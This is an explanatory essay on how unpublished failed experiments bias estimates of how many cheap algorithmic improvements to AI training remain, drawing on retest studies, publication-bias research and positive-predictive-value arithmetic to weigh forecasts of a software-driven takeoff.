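# Survivorship bias in estimating the remaining supply of cheap algorithmic improvements in AI

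## Algorithmic improvements and the missing count of failures

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power ("compute"), and partly because researchers find better ways of using it. An algorithmic improvement is a change to a model's design or training procedure that lets the model reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from over 200 language models that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

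Forecasters use records like this one to estimate how many cheap algorithmic improvements remain undiscovered and how fast AI could improve through software alone once AI systems do the research. The record consists almost entirely of changes that worked. Researchers tried many others that failed and published few of those failures, so the number of attempts behind the known successes is missing. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection when the others are unseen. Forecasters disagree about whether it distorts these estimates and, if so, by how much.

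### How researchers test a change

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which learn to predict text. Their dominant design is the Transformer, a type of neural network that a Google team published in 2017. A program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step updates each token's list with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance, and the feedforward step uses a small network to transform each list separately. The numbers that govern these steps are the model's parameters, which training adjusts over many thousands of rounds to improve the predictions.

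Training loss measures how bad the predictions still are. For language models it is usually the per-token cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position $i$. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2.18 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 11%. Researchers often compute the same quantity on text that the model did not train on, so that memorising earns no credit.

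To find out whether a change helps, researchers compare it with a baseline, the same recipe without the change. Once a change becomes standard, the next candidate has to beat a recipe that includes it. For example, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested a wide range of published changes against a 223-million-parameter Transformer that already differed from the 2017 design in two ways. It applied a rescaling step before each part of a layer instead of after, because all current implementations had adopted that change, and it used a later method of representing word order because this made the model easier to train.

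Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They complicate the comparison, since a new idea may perform worse only because the settings suited the old recipe. Fedus and colleagues held the settings fixed, arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning.

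Chance also complicates the count of failures. Two runs of an identical recipe end at slightly different losses if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the parameters' starting values and usually the order of the training text. Fedus and colleagues ran their baseline five times, for an eighth of the full training length, and got a mean loss of 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005. This variation is the noise floor. Replacing the baseline's activation function (a simple formula inside the feedforward step) with GeLU gave a mean loss of 2.179, too close to the baseline to be evidence of an improvement. Replacing it with SwiGLU gave 2.127, eleven standard deviations below the baseline.

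A trial is one idea, implemented and compared with a baseline. The hit rate is the share of trials that pass a stated test of success, and its denominator includes the failures. The test needs to be stated because the same set of ideas can have three different hit rates depending on whether success means lower loss than the baseline, lower loss by more than the noise floor, or lower loss in somebody else's code. A gain transfers if it persists in another codebase, on another task or at another model size.

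### Measuring a gain

Losses are awkward to compare across experiments, so researchers convert them into compute. If the baseline needs 100 units of compute to reach a target loss and a modified recipe needs 80, the modification's compute-equivalent gain is 100/80, or 1.25. An algorithmic win is any change with a gain above 1.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function, $f(C)$, defined so that the new recipe with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old recipe with compute $C$. In the example, $f(100)$ is 1.25. They use a function because the gain may be 1.25 at 100 units of compute and quite different at 100 million, in which case a small experiment measures the gain only at its own scale.

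An earlier definition, from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), starts with the performance that the new method reaches with compute $C$. If the old method would need compute $C'$ to match it, the gain is $C'/C$. In the example, the old recipe would need 125 units to match what the new one does with 100, as long as the gain is the same at both sizes. Davidson and colleagues used the measure for techniques added after the main training run, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't necessarily make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute.

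Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic improvement from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues put the total from that estimate at a factor of about 22,000. If gains multiplied cleanly, which they often don't, 45 successive improvements of 1.25 times each would be enough to produce that total. The total would be the same whether those 45 came from 50 trials or 50,000, because it doesn't depend on how many changes failed.

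### Overhang and takeoff

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of improvements that existing hardware would already allow but that nobody has yet found or adopted. People use the term "overhang" inconsistently. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes nearly the same situation, in which new algorithms turn out to use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the older phrase "hardware overhang" to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software, so many more systems soon follow the first. Under a LessWrong post titled *prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang*, a commenter objected that another writer had just used "hardware overhang" for the condition the post described. The poster conceded the point and settled on "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms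 overhang", a clearer term that few people use.

Nobody can observe the size of an algorithmic overhang directly, so forecasters infer it from how easily past improvements came. A missing count of failures could distort that inference.

The overhang matters most for forecasts of a software-driven takeoff, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates without more chips. A forecasting framework from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy shows how this could work in principle. It defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, so one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In those terms, a win of 1.25 has the same effect as 25% more chips but requires no new factories. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies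 such scenarios, gives a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten. How long such a run could last depends partly on how many wins are left and how many trials each one takes.

### The same ten successes from two histories

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. The American military was inclined to armour the parts of its aircraft that had the most hits when they returned. The statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that hits fell evenly over a plane, so the parts with few holes were the ones where a hit brought it down. He could turn this reasoning into an estimate because he knew how many planes had set out as well as how many had come back (400 and 380 in the worked example in Casselman's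 *The Legend of Abraham Wald*).

A history of AI research lists the ideas that worked and leaves out the ones that failed. Ho and colleagues note that many surveys of language modelling describe specific innovations in detail, among them the Transformer, layer normalisation, FlashAttention and rotary position embeddings. A history might describe ten such innovations, all genuine and widely used. Researchers could have made 20 attempts to find them or 2,000, and a reader could not tell which, because the history would list the same ten innovations with the same dates and gains.

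If the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, its chance of success is 50% after the short history and 0.5% after the long one. Ten more attempts would almost certainly produce at least one win after the short history, but the chance is only about 5% after the long one. A laboratory with the long history would have a 61% chance of finding nothing in a hundred more attempts. If each attempt costs $1,000 in compute, a win costs an average of $2,000 after the short history and $200,000 after the long one, so only the first can fairly be called cheap.

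The number of ideas tried also affects how likely the successes are to be real. If a laboratory accepts a change when its loss beats the baseline by a margin that luck alone would produce once in 200 comparisons, twenty useless ideas would yield a false success about one time in ten, while two thousand would yield about ten false successes, as many as the whole list contains. Wide adoption gives some protection, because a fluke tends to disappear when other teams try it, but a newly published result has not yet been tested this way.

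The toy case leaves out time. The 2,000 attempts may have taken no longer than the 20 if more people worked on them or each one was quicker. Two research communities can therefore progress at the same rate even if one has a hit rate a hundred times higher than the other's.

### Three denominators

Wald's count was simple because planes are easy to count. Ideas are not, and at least three different totals could serve as the denominator.

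The largest count is the number of ideas conceived, which neither outsiders nor the laboratories themselves can measure. A researcher may think of a change, see a flaw in it and drop it before writing any code, and hardly anybody records such ideas. Even a complete record would not settle the total, because it is unclear whether twenty variants of one activation function are one idea or twenty.

The next count is the number of ideas tested in private. Each test used staff time and compute, so this count best reflects the resources needed to find an improvement that works. A laboratory that keeps good logs could count its own tests, but an outsider could do so only if the laboratory released the logs, including the failures, and companies have obvious commercial reasons not to.

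Fedus and colleagues give a rare look at what such logs contain. They retested the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the standard settings its loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. Of the 25 other configurations they then tried, two improved on the initial result, the better of them reaching 2.265, but none matched the baseline. By the definition given above, this is one failed trial, yet it took more than 25 training runs, few of which would have appeared in a paper from an ordinary project. Anyone who uses a hit rate to estimate the effort per successful improvement has to know whether the denominator counts trials or training runs.

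People outside a laboratory can count only the ideas that were published. That total is also the most selective, because researchers mostly write up a modification after it has beaten a baseline in their own tests. Whether those gains hold up when other people retest them is a separate question. The dataset behind the eight-month halving time has the same limit. Ho and colleagues gathered most of their models from around 200 papers, so the dataset omits recipes that their inventors abandoned without publishing.

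The hit rate for algorithmic ideas depends heavily on which ideas are counted. In an invented example, researchers conceive 5,000 ideas, test 2,000 and publish 100, and ten come into wide use. The hit rate is 0.2% of the ideas conceived, 0.5% of those tested or 10% of those published. An outsider would calculate the 10% figure, but it is the least suited to predicting what happens when a laboratory, or an AI system working for it, tries something new.

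People disagree about what the unseen failures mean for the forecasts. Some argue that many cheap improvements remain, because people found large gains with modest effort and AI systems could search far more widely on existing chips. Others argue that the known gains came alongside many unseen failures, and that counting these should lower both the expected yield of the next attempt and the estimate of what is left. A third view is that takeoff forecasts already account for the failures, because they relate progress to all research effort, including the effort that went into dead ends, through a quantity called the returns to software research, or $r$.

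## The view that many cheap improvements remain

People who expect many cheap improvements to remain often point to how simple some known ones are. Rectified linear units and gated linear units, two changes inside the feedforward step, each take a line or two of code. Both are now common, and researchers could apparently have tried them years earlier. On this view, if researchers overlooked such simple ideas for years, they are probably overlooking others now.

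### Two late tricks

A neural network needs a nonlinear step between its rounds of multiplication and addition, because without one any number of layers collapses into a single layer. The activation function supplies that step. For decades the usual choice was the sigmoid,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

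$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Kunihiko Fukushima used the ReLU in 1969, in a network for detecting visual features. It became standard only from about 2011, when Glorot, Bordes and Bengio showed that deep networks built with it could learn well from labelled data alone, without the preliminary training stage that such networks usually needed at the time. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the ReLU as an example in *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*. People had good reasons to prefer the sigmoid, since its outputs fall in a sensible range and it has useful links to probability theory, but the ReLU works much better.

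Gated linear units have a shorter history. In the original Transformer, the feedforward step takes a token's list of numbers $x$ and computes $\max(0, xW_1)W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of parameters. A gated version computes

$$(\sigma(xW) \otimes xV)\,W_2$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sigmoid half acts as a gate: a value near 0 shuts an entry off and a value near 1 lets it through. The change costs one extra table, $V$, and one extra multiplication. A researcher who wants to keep the number of parameters the same can make the lists inside the step two-thirds as long.

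In 2016, Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, using them in language models that process all the words of a passage at once. The new gates gave higher accuracy and trained faster than an older style of gate. The Transformer appeared in June 2017, but Shazeer did not report putting gates into its feedforward step until February 2020, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. He replaced the gate's sigmoid with other functions and found that some versions, including SwiGLU, beat both ReLU and GeLU. SwiGLU also did well when Narang, Fedus and colleagues retested published changes to the Transformer in 2021. Google's PaLM used it in 2022 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. By May 2024 it was the most common gated variant in recent large models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language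 Models* (2024).

Someone had to discover gated units by experiment, because theory would not have suggested them. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) acknowledges that the reasons they work are still poorly understood.

### From late tricks to undiscovered ones

The inference has four steps:

1. The trick is simple. A competent programmer could have written it in an afternoon.
2. It is useful, since large models kept it after many teams had tried it.
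3. It came late. Years passed between the time when somebody could have tested it and the time when the field took it up.
4. During those years the trick was available and nobody was using it. Unless the field has become much better at searching, similar tricks are available now.

Little's law, from queueing theory, gives a way to put a number on the last step. It holds that the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If the field adopts one simple trick a year, then about ten are waiting at any moment if the average wait is ten years, but only one if it is one year. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either the rate or the wait. The argument therefore depends on how long typical tricks wait, and the ReLU may be far from typical. Tricks that people adopted within months don't become well-known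 stories, so the famous cases probably exaggerate the average wait. The record also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out tricks that nobody has found yet, however long they have been available.

Survivorship bias mainly weakens the first step of this argument. The ReLU looks simple in hindsight, but a researcher choosing an activation function in 1990 could have written down hundreds of equally short formulas, and the historical record doesn't show how many of them people tried and dropped. Writing one down takes little effort, but finding a good one takes, on average, the effort of one trial divided by the hit rate. The argument can therefore be right that other tricks remain but wrong that they take little effort to find.

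Newer evidence for this view has the same weakness. Several groups have reported AI systems making progress on hard optimisation problems, including a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, warns that such results are hard to generalise from because successes are more likely to be reported.

### Who expects a large supply

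Some people accept that the hit rate is low but argue that it doesn't matter much. A commenter on an AI forum called the existing literature an "innovation overhang": published computer science and neuroscience contain many leads that automated researchers could follow up by combining ideas from different papers or running old, forgotten ideas on modern hardware. Many of these attempts would succeed even if each had a poor chance. For example, at the 0.5% hit rate of the long history described earlier, 10,000 attempts would yield about 50 successes. At $1,000 an attempt, they would cost $10 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford. This assumes that the hit rate doesn't fall after the most promising combinations have been tried.

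A critic in the same discussion objected that laboratories already have more ideas than computing power to test them. The commenter replied that this depends on the experiment. Testing a small tweak to a very large model takes a lot of compute and little researcher time, but testing many new ideas at small scale takes little compute and a lot of researcher time, which AI researchers would supply. He also guessed that laboratories spend only about 4% of their compute on experiments, so diverting training compute to experiments would raise the experimental budget about sixteenfold. Both sides were guessing about what happens inside companies, and I know of no public figures that would settle the question.

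Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he expected an AI to make major gains by doing better computer science than its human inventors, using computing power it already had or could rent. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection works by random mutation and has no foresight, yet the fossil record shows no sign that each further improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the one before. He reasoned that if such a crude search kept finding improvements, a more intelligent one should find many more.

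Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that natural selection went through between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ organisms before it produced humans. He also recognized that a form of survivorship bias affects this evidence. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody exists to notice, so one success on Earth reveals little about how often evolution produces intelligence. He concluded that this consideration gives little detailed guidance either way. His argument supports the idea that much better algorithms than ours are possible, but it has little bearing on how many cheap improvements remain in a recipe that thousands of engineers have already worked on. He also wrote it four years before the Transformer existed.

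Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects one large discovery. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that lets people do everything from farming to rocketry. He thinks that once a system built on this core does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects training to need about one consumer gaming chip. He thinks the sharp jump would come even without AI doing AI research, which Yudkowsky considered very important.

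This claim could be true even if almost no small improvements remain. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines the popular story that language models have a long tail of algorithmic improvements, and in a July 2026 note to his earlier post he calls that story somewhat misleading. A low success rate for changes to the Transformer is also weak evidence against his view, because those trials did not test the kind of algorithm he has in mind.

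The better evidence against Byrnes is that decades of work on the brain have not found the core. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also points out that an elegant solution can take a long time to find. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* noted that several newer designs match the Transformer without substantially beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the designs may have the same limit because they use the same approach. The cortex shows that some algorithm of this power exists, but not that it is simple enough for people to find soon.

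### Failed ideas that deserved a better test

Supporters of this view also respond to the count of failures by arguing that a failed trial may reflect a bad test of a good idea. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would help if implemented properly, and its tests catch one in five of the good ones. Its log contains 10 wins and 990 failures, and 40 of those failures are good ideas. A laboratory with perfect tests and only 10 good ideas among its 1,000 would have the same 1% hit rate, but no good ideas left to recover.

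Noise alone can cause misses on this scale. If an idea truly lowers the loss by 0.005, the same as the noise floor that Narang and colleagues measured, and a laboratory runs the baseline and the new recipe once each, the difference in loss between the two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007. A laboratory that accepts only differences at least twice that large will reject the idea about nine times in ten. Bugs in the code and settings tuned for the old recipe cause further misses, and AI agents running experiments can also wrongly reject good ideas.

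Yudkowsky's account of human science fits this reply. He lists many sources of waste, including years of schooling, slow communication between people, and institutions that discard useful contributions. The more wasteful the search has been, the weaker its failures are as evidence about how many improvements remain.

Recovering the missed ideas would still take many training runs. In the example, nobody knows which 40 of the 990 failures are good, so somebody has to retest them all. If a careful retest takes 25 training runs, about as many as Narang and colleagues used on the Universal Transformer, retesting all 990 would take 24,750 runs. Even if this recovers all 40, that is about 620 runs per win, against 100 the first time. Bad testing is a good reason to think that more wins remain, but those wins are likely to take more runs to find than the ones people have already found.

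### Why the tricks came late

The argument from tricks discovered late also depends on people having overlooked them. Researchers may instead have lacked the hardware, data or software to see the benefit.

Most of the ReLU's 42-year delay has explanations other than oversight. Its advantage comes in training by backpropagation, which passes an error signal backwards through the layers to adjust the parameters and became widely known only in 1986. Each sigmoid multiplies the signal by at most 0.25, so unless the parameters compensate, two layers shrink it by a factor of at least 16 and ten layers by a factor of at least about a million. The ReLU passes the signal through at full strength wherever its input is positive. This matters far more in deep networks, which were hard to train before fast chips and large labelled datasets became available in the 2000s. Missing software explains less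 of the delay, because the ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1 and is trivial to program by hand. A researcher in the 1990s could have tried it in a five-layer network, so oversight explains some of the delay, but much less than four decades.

A lack of hardware does not explain the delay in adopting gated units well. Dauphin and colleagues had already trained them on a large text dataset in 2016, and Google had ample compute when the Transformer appeared. The field does seem to have overlooked their use in Transformers, but only for the 32 months between the Transformer and Shazeer's paper. The delay after that was mostly the time a published result took to spread. The ReLU's delay was much longer but is weaker evidence of oversight. Assuming one trick is adopted a year, Little's law gives about three tricks waiting if the gated units are typical, and 42 if the ReLU's full delay is used instead.

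Other improvements may have come late because they do little at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past changes to language-model training lowered the loss by more at larger amounts of compute. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT group behind the Gundlach paper, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in training to such changes. A competent early test of one on a small model could have found no benefit. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that on a weak enough computer, the first algorithms may perform so badly that improving them isn't worth the effort. A lack of compute may even explain why nobody has found Byrnes's core. One of his commenters estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five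 years later.

If old ideas failed because of hardware, they are worth retrying, because chips have improved since people abandoned them. This supports the forum argument for scaling up forgotten ideas. It gives less support to the case for a software-driven takeoff, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. AI researchers could work through the ideas that today's hardware has made worth trying, but without better hardware they would not gain more ideas of this kind.

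## The view that counting failures shrinks the estimate

Forecasters who expect many cheap improvements reason mainly from successes. Their critics reply that the published record is a poor sample of what has been tried, because researchers leave failures unpublished, compare new methods with weak baselines, report their luckiest runs and favor large results when choosing what to publish. If so, ideas work less often than the record suggests, and the ones that work bring smaller gains than reported.

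### Failures that nobody publishes

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a negative result in machine learning as one in which a method fails to predict significantly better than existing methods. Researchers sometimes publish failures of established methods, for instance when a replication falls short of the original, but they rarely publish failures of new ones. They often abandon an idea that can't beat the best existing one, because reviewers are unlikely to accept the paper. According to *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), failures go unpublished both because authors are reluctant to report them and because journals prefer successes, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

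One of the few careful counts comes from a neighbouring field, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Neural networks might do this faster than the standard programs engineers have refined over decades. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) took a random sample of papers on such attempts and found 232 whose abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

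Abstracts would look similar in a field where neural networks nearly always won. McGreivy and Hakim therefore looked at 60 papers on a technique well known to be slower than the standard programs, whose authors presumably knew they would lose a speed comparison. Only five of these papers (8%) reported speed in the abstract, and seven reported it anywhere. Among 76 papers that claimed to beat the standard programs, 61 (80%) reported speed in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof, but they could not name another explanation.

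Psychology offers a more direct comparison because some of its journals accept studies based on their question and methods, before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 papers that journals had accepted in advance. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this route for riskier hypotheses. Machine learning has hardly adopted the practice, so nobody can make the same comparison there.

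Karl and colleagues point out that unpublished failures also lead to repeated work, because researchers who can't see a failure may run much the same experiment again. If ten groups try the same bad idea, the true denominator grows by ten trials, though only one idea was tested. Past progress therefore took more work than the published record shows. This also gives the optimists some support, because a company whose AI researchers shared one log of failures would avoid some of the repetition.

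### Weak baselines

Researchers can also turn a failure into an apparent success. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) lists several ways, including selective reporting and changing the method after seeing the results. In machine learning, researchers can easily do this by comparing a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one, often without meaning to mislead. Suppose a researcher spends a month adjusting the settings of a new method but runs the old one with settings from an earlier paper. The new method may perform better only because of the adjustment, and the same month might have helped the old method just as much.

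In the retest by Narang and colleagues, trying 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer lowered its loss by 0.135, about two and a half times the improvement from SwiGLU. The standard settings probably suited this design unusually badly, so most recipes would gain less from tuning.

McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat standard programs (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough neural network with a slow, highly accurate program that would also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient program when much better ones existed. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard program did better in seven. In one case, a claimed 12-fold speed-up became a 35- to 500-fold slowdown. Real advantages also shrank, one of them from about 1,000-fold to 7-fold. Papers with fair baselines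 tended to claim smaller gains, which suggests that the most impressive claims were the least reliable.

The ten papers were mostly highly cited ones on simpler problems, so seven out of ten may not be typical even of this field. Many machine-learning researchers also knew little about the standard programs for simulating fluids. Language-model researchers know their baseline much better and probably choose a weak one less often. The 79% shows how badly a literature can mislead its readers, but a forecaster shouldn't apply it to language-model training.

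### Lucky runs and inflated gains

A researcher with a good baseline can still mislead by reporting only the best of several runs. Narang and colleagues measured a noise floor of 0.005, so if a researcher runs a useless change five times and reports only the best run, its loss will be about 0.006 below the baseline's average. With twenty runs, the apparent gain rises to about 0.009. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives an exact formula for this kind of gain when all the candidates are equally good, so the gain comes only from selection. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of contests on Kaggle, where teams compete to build the best predictive model. In several contests, the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

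Selection also exaggerates the gains of ideas that do work, an effect known as the winner's curse. The idea in the earlier example truly lowers the loss by 0.005 but passes the laboratory's test only about one time in ten. When it passes by chance, its average measured gain is about 0.017, about three and a half times the true one. If the laboratory publishes only what it accepts, readers will see the larger figure.

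The exaggeration grows as a test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulated study with a power of 6%. Results that passed the usual significance test overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from papers that mostly reported no significance test. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate statistical power, which by convention means at least 80%, and that about 51% would have passed a significance test. On one GLUE test with 1,725 items, an improvement had to reach about 1.6 percentage points for adequate power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6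 points.

Card and colleagues also checked whether smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, using experiments from 41 conference papers in which people rated text written by language systems. The pattern was slight and well within chance, so they drew no strong conclusion from it. Their paper therefore gives better evidence that tests are weak than that failures go unreported.

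### How many claimed wins are real

A short formula gives the share of claimed wins that are real, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV):

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the true share of tested ideas that are good, $p$ is the chance that a good idea passes its test (the test's power), and $\alpha$ is the chance that a useless idea passes (the false-positive rate). The numerator counts the good ideas that pass, and the denominator counts all ideas that pass, good or useless.

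The formula became famous through Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, an essay about medical research that credits earlier work for the underlying result. Ioannidis wrote it with $R$, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, and $\beta$, the chance of missing a true one:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}$$

Substituting $R = \pi/(1-\pi)$ and $p = 1-\beta$ gives the first version.

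Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good ($\pi = 0.1$), and detect a good one 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$). With the conventional $\alpha$ of 0.05, they accept 80 good ideas and 45 useless ones. Now suppose they run each idea seven times and keep the best run. A useless idea has a 95% chance of failing each time, so the effective $\alpha$, the chance that at least one run passes, is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 0.3.

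| | One run per idea ($\alpha = 0.05$) | Best run reported (effective $\alpha = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Useless ideas accepted | 45 | 270 |
| Claimed wins | 125 | 350 |
| Share of claimed wins that are real | 64% | 23% |

The 23% is slightly too low, because seven runs also give a good idea more chances to pass. If the runs are independent, nearly all 100 good ideas pass and the share rises to about 27%. Either way, someone who could see every trial would count a hit rate of at least 35%, although only 10% of the ideas were good.

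Ioannidis added a term $u$ for bias, the share of would-be failures that researchers report as successes because of how they designed, analysed or reported the study. Weak baselines are one source of this bias. If $u$ is 0.1 and each idea gets one run, the share of reported wins that are real falls from 64% to 39%.

The errors compound. If 23% of claimed wins are real and the winner's curse doubles the apparent size of those, the average claimed win delivers about 11% of its reported gain. A forecaster who accepted the reported gains would overestimate their total value about ninefold.

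These figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured for language-model training, and critics have objected to how Ioannidis chose his. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (2007), Goodman and Greenland agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called his argument partly circular because his model allowed no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis replied in 2007 that the formula works with any value of $\alpha$.

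The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal in machine learning, because large gains are much bigger than the noise. SwiGLU beat the baseline by eleven standard deviations in the retest by Narang and colleagues. Luck almost never produces a gap that large, so $\alpha$ is close to zero and the PPV is close to 100% even if good ideas are rare. The formula gives much more reason to doubt gains that are about the size of the noise.

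The labels "good" and "useless" are also a simplification. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Changes to a training recipe have effects of every size, and a compute-equivalent gain of 1.001 is real but hardly worth having. A forecaster has to choose a minimum gain before $\pi$ has a definite value.

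Replication also quickly makes claims more reliable, as *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed for research in general. Suppose an independent team gives each of the 350 claimed wins one fair run, with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $p$ at 0.8. About 64 good ideas and 14 useless ones would pass, so 83% of the remaining wins would be real. Independent retests of published changes are therefore much better evidence for a forecast than the original papers.

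### Experiments as the limit on progress

Some sceptics of a fast takeoff give reasons other than publication bias. In 2025, Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described several factors that slow AI progress. His post *State of play of AI progress* responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research first twofold and eventually a hundredfold. Lambert thought speed-ups of that size would be possible only if computing efficiency and the difficulty of writing code were all that held research back.

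In his experience, much of the work is examining data, building intuition and launching large runs on a hunch. He worked on Tülu 3, where a small synthetic dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that researchers could not have reached by improving a score step by step. He also expected each change to matter less as systems gained more parts, such as search, memory and the ability to run code.

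Lambert also argued that scarce computing power would slow automated research. He doubted that companies would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute, because all the leading laboratories are short of it and most of it goes to fairly well-known gains for the next model. This would limit the number of trials whatever the hit rate. But the limit depends partly on company policy, which a company could change if it expected large returns from automated research. In March 2026, Lambert accepted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI self-improvement is real and that AI tools are transforming research jobs, but he still did not expect it to lead to a fast takeoff.

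An undated essay from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners goes further, reporting that researchers have thousands of untested ideas and that the overlooked bottleneck is designing good experiments, running them and analysing the results. Based on conversations with researchers, it says that between 30% and 80% of training runs fail, usually because of faults in code, data or hardware. The essay argues that better tools can help, and venture investors like its author can profit from companies that sell them.

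Even so, a hit rate depends on whether crashed runs are counted. If 80% of runs crash, a hit rate of 10% per completed run is only 2% per run launched, and more reliable software could raise the latter from 2% to 10% without any improvement in the ideas. Lee's preliminary scheme sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. Only the sound experiments are clear evidence that an idea doesn't work.

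The essay also warns that researchers with enough compute can keep running new seeds until one gives a statistically significant result, even if the effect is negligible. AI researchers would make this easier because they could run far more trials. Unless laboratories also used stricter tests, many of the additional positive results would be false.

### Low hit rates and the number of wins that exist

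Counting failures can show that the hit rate is low and wins are expensive to find, but that isn't enough to estimate how many wins exist. The total also depends on the number of possible ideas. If 1% of ideas work and each trial costs $1,000, a win costs $100,000 on average. That average is the same for a pool of a thousand ideas, which contains ten wins, and a pool of a million, which contains ten thousand.

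Ioannidis's own example illustrates the difference. He imagined researchers testing 100,000 genetic variants for a link to schizophrenia, of which about ten are truly linked, so the true hit rate is one in 10,000. If a test with 60% power and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 flags a variant, the chance that the link is real is only about 0.12%. He based the figure of ten on what geneticists knew about the heritability of the disease, not on the hit rate, which he could calculate only because he also knew how many variants the researchers would test. Much larger studies have since linked more than 200 regions of the genome to schizophrenia, most with weaker effects than he assumed.

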